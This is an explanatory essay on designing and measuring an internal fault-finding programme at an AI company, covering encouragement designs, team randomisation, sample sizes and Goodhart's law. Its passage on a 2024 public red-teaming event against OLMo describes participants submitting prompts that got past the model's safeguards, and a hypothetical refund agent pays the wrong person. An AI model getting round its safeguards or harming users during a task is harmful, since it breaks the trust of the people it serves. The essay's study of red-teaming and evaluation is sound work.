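*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) used this calculation to study Copilot, an AI coding assistant. In September 2022, Microsoft emailed a random half of 1,746 developers to offer them the tool. Only 8.5 per cent signed up in the first two weeks, but the share reached 42.5 per cent after two reminders in February. Almost nobody in the other half had access, so the experiment was stricter than a pure encouragement design.

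Cui and colleagues also compared developers who had adopted Copilot with those who hadn't, adjusting for each developer's earlier productivity. At Microsoft, this comparison suggested that Copilot raised the number of completed code changes by 8 per cent, while the estimate based on random assignment was 27 per cent. At the consultancy Accenture, the same comparison gave 53 per cent and random assignment gave 18 per cent. So a company can't correct for selection by assuming that comparing volunteers with non-volunteers always overstates the effect. The margins of error were wide, though, and chance could explain some of these gaps.

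### What the calculation assumes

The division gives the right answer only under certain conditions, which Bansak (2016) sets out in *A Generalized Approach to Power Analysis for Local Average Treatment Effects*. The company must assign the invitations at random, and the invitations must change uptake, because otherwise the divisor would be zero.

The invitation must also affect the number of faults reported only by getting people to take part. Piotr's email to Ruth could easily break this condition, because after reading that her agent had paid the wrong person, she might check her own code and report a fault without coming to a session. In the story experiment, practitioners listed more harms straight after reading a sticky story. If four of the 12 extra faults came from engineers who read the invitation but stayed away, participation produced only eight, and its true effect was 0.20 faults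 per persuaded engineer instead of 0.30. To reduce this risk, the company could put the same story in both messages and vary only whether a colleague makes the request.

Finally, there must be no engineers who would join after an ordinary email but refuse a personal invitation. Someone who dislikes pressure from colleagues might do that. The company can't detect such people from the uptake figures, because it sees each engineer's response to only one message.

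Even when all the conditions hold, the 0.30 applies only to engineers whom the personal invitation persuaded. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) explains that the data contain no estimate for the others, because nobody sees how engineers who always join would have done without the programme, or how those who always refuse would have done in it. A company that made sessions compulsory because of the 0.30 would be guessing at the effect on the other 70 per cent of its engineers.

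### When colleagues talk to each other

The calculation also assumes that inviting one engineer doesn't affect others, which is unlikely to be true within a team. At the university benefits fair, the letters also drew in colleagues who hadn't received one.

Suppose Ruth gets a personal invitation, learns a new way to test refunds and teaches it to Anil, who got the ordinary email and never attends. Anil then reports a fault he would otherwise have missed. If this happens six times across the company, the ordinary-email group reports 94 faults instead of 88, and its average rises to 0.47. The difference between the groups halves to 0.03 and the estimated effect to 0.15, so the programme would appear less effective because its lessons had spread.

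Contact between the groups can also exaggerate the effect. If Ruth reports a fault that Anil would have found a week later, the fault is counted for her group instead of his, although the company has found no more faults than it would have otherwise.

The usual solution is to randomise whole teams, so that Ruth and Anil get the same kind of invitation. Microsoft did this for 1,130 of its developers, in teams that averaged about six people, and randomised another 616 individually. Engineers may still talk to friends in other teams, so teams that work closely together should go into the same group.

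#### The cost in sample size

If the company randomises by team, it needs to include more engineers than if it randomises individually, because teammates tend to resemble one another. They share a manager, a product and a release date. If all ten members of a team always behaved identically, the company would learn no more from observing all ten than from observing one.

Statisticians measure this resemblance with the intra-cluster correlation, which is 0 if teammates are no more alike than strangers and 1 if they are identical. Hemming, Girling and colleagues (2011), in *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials*, give the standard adjustment for groups of equal size:

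> Increase in sample size = 1 + (team size − 1) × correlation

With teams of ten, the company needs 1.45 times as many engineers if the correlation is 0.05, and 1.9 times as many if it is 0.10. Correlations between 0 and 0.10 are common in medical research, but nobody seems to have published one for volunteering in AI companies. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015) warn in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* that this simple adjustment doesn't suit every trial.

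### How many engineers a trial needs

Researchers often plan for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference and a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm when there is none. The sample size they need depends heavily on what they measure.

A change in uptake is relatively easy to detect. If the company randomises individuals, detecting a rise from 10 to 30 per cent takes about 60 engineers in each group. If it randomises teams of ten, and the correlation in uptake within teams is 0.05, it takes about 85 engineers, or nine teams, in each group.

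Serious faults are much harder because the difference is so small. A standard formula for comparing rates, used in the Ethiopian trial *Effect of household water treatment with chlorine on diarrhea among children*, also works for faults:

> Engineers per group = 7.84 × (0.50 + 0.44) ÷ (0.50 − 0.44)² ≈ 2,050

The 7.84 comes from the 80 and 5 per cent targets. The company would need about 4,100 engineers in total, or 5,900 in nearly 600 teams after the adjustment for teams of ten. Even 5,900 is optimistic, because the formula assumes that faults occur at random, but a few talented engineers may find most of them.

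With only 400 engineers, the trial in the example had about a one in seven chance of detecting the effect. Its estimate of 0.30 faults per persuaded engineer has a margin of error from roughly −0.4 to 1.0. The result is therefore compatible with the programme having no effect and with every persuaded engineer finding an extra serious fault.

Making the invitation more persuasive helps more than modestly increasing the number of engineers. If the personal invitation raised uptake by 40 percentage points instead of 20, and the effect on each persuaded engineer stayed the same, the average would rise by 0.12 faults. The company would then need about 540 engineers in each group instead of 2,050.

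### What a company with 12 teams can learn

Suppose a company has 12 teams of ten and gives six of them personal invitations. Under a quick check from Hemming and colleagues, such a trial is feasible only if the number of teams in each group is greater than the sample size for individual randomisation multiplied by the correlation. For serious faults, 2,050 multiplied by 0.05 is about 102, so the company would need more than 102 teams in each group, however large the teams were.

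This limit affects larger trials too. In Hemming and colleagues' example, a health authority had 20 midwifery teams for each group and wanted to detect a rise in breastfeeding from 40 to 50 per cent. With individual randomisation, that would take 385 women in each group. At a correlation of 0.07, the check gives a minimum of 27 teams per group, so 20 would be too few however many women were recruited from each team.

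The company with 12 teams can still learn about uptake. It has roughly a 65 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 10 to 30 per cent, though the formula somewhat overstates this chance with so few teams. A very consistent result would be convincing. For example, if the invitation made no difference, the chance that the six invited teams would have the six highest uptakes is only one in 924, because there are 924 ways to choose six teams out of 12.

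Counting repeatable tests may also be more informative than counting serious faults, because volunteers are likely to produce more tests than they find serious faults. The organiser could read every report and follow up every fault, which may not be possible at a company with thousands of engineers. Interviews with people who declined could reveal a problem that needs fixing regardless of the statistics, such as a session that clashes with a weekly release.

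If managers don't want to leave any team out, the company can invite all 12 in a random order, perhaps three each month, and use those still waiting as the comparison. One of the companies that Cui and colleagues studied did this with 3,054 developers, but some teams got access only six weeks before others. The estimated increase in completed code changes was 54 per cent, but the margin of error was wide enough to include no increase. A small company should leave longer gaps between invitations.

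Several companies could also run the same trial and combine their results. Cui and colleagues pooled three experiments with 4,867 developers and estimated that access to an AI coding assistant increased completed tasks by 26 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 6 to 46 per cent.

### When a measure becomes a target

A count that describes a programme well may stop doing so once people have a reason to increase it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. In 2026 Amazon ranked staff by how many tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes) they used in its internal AI tool. *'That doesn't sound very healthy'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that some employees ran trivial tasks to climb the leaderboard. Amazon had told staff that the ranking would not affect their performance reviews, but several worried that managers were watching it anyway. Meta had a similar leaderboard,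 and Fortune (2026) reported that the companies soon scrapped the tracking.

DORA's *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing* points out that tokens are easy to waste because they measure what goes into the work rather than what comes out. Attendance has the same weakness. Suppose a director sets a target of 60 people at each session and managers send whoever is free. Attendance doubles from 30 to 60, but the number who complete useful work stays at 12. The share doing useful work falls from 40 to 20 per cent, which the organiser would notice only if she counted both groups.

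Targets for the number of reports can fail similarly. At a public red-teaming event in August 2024, 495 people looked for flaws in OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI. They submitted 200 reports, and the judges sent most of them back at the first stage of review, according to *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024). The judges wanted evidence of systematic failures, but many participants each submitted just one prompt that had got past the model's safeguards.

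To keep people motivated, the judges began paying $50 for interesting single prompts and $500 for systematic failures. The smaller prize "opened the floodgates" to attacks that participants could mass-produce, and by the end of the first day the judges had stopped paying it for attempts to get round the safeguards. But McGregor and colleagues think one security engineer would have given up without the early payments, and he went on to win several of the larger prizes.

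The event's software recorded every prompt and answer, so participants could not hide the attempts in which the model behaved well. Spot checks of these records found several reports whose claims didn't match the data. After a participant showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it false, the developers updated the documentation to state that the model was not meant for that purpose.

A count of reports can rise for good or bad reasons, as happened at curl, a widely used open-source tool for transferring data. The project paid for reports of security faults until early 2026, when it ended the payments because of a flood of worthless AI-generated submissions. According to LWN, its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, said that reporters labelled every fault critical because they hoped for a reward. He asked them to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after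 three or four reports.

By April, curl was receiving reports at about twice the 2025 rate, but this time they were mostly good, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), a post on Stenberg's blog. About 15 or 16 per cent described a confirmed vulnerability, at least as high a share as before the flood. Ending the payments may have helped, but AI tools had also improved, so it's unclear how much difference the money made. The case still shows why an organiser should record both the total number of reports and the share that reviewers confirm.

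The table suggests checks for four possible targets in an internal programme.

| Target | How people could meet it without helping | Check |
|---|---|---|
| 60 people at each session | Managers send whoever is free | Count how many complete useful work |
| 100 reports a quarter | Volunteers split one fault into several reports | Merge reports with the same cause and rerun a random sample |
| 20 serious faults a quarter | Volunteers exaggerate the harm | Have reviewers grade faults without knowing who found them |
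| 90 per cent of reports confirmed | Volunteers keep doubtful findings to themselves | Compare reports with the session logs |

The last row shows that a measure of quality can also fail when used as a target. If Ruth sees the refund agent do something alarming once in 30 attempts, she may not report it for fear of lowering the programme's score.

Targets can also spoil an experiment. If the company tells the engineers who receive personal invitations that it is counting the faults they report, they may report problems they would normally fix without mentioning. Reviewers should therefore grade reports from both groups without knowing who received which invitation. They could also search the records of ordinary repairs for serious faults that nobody reported.
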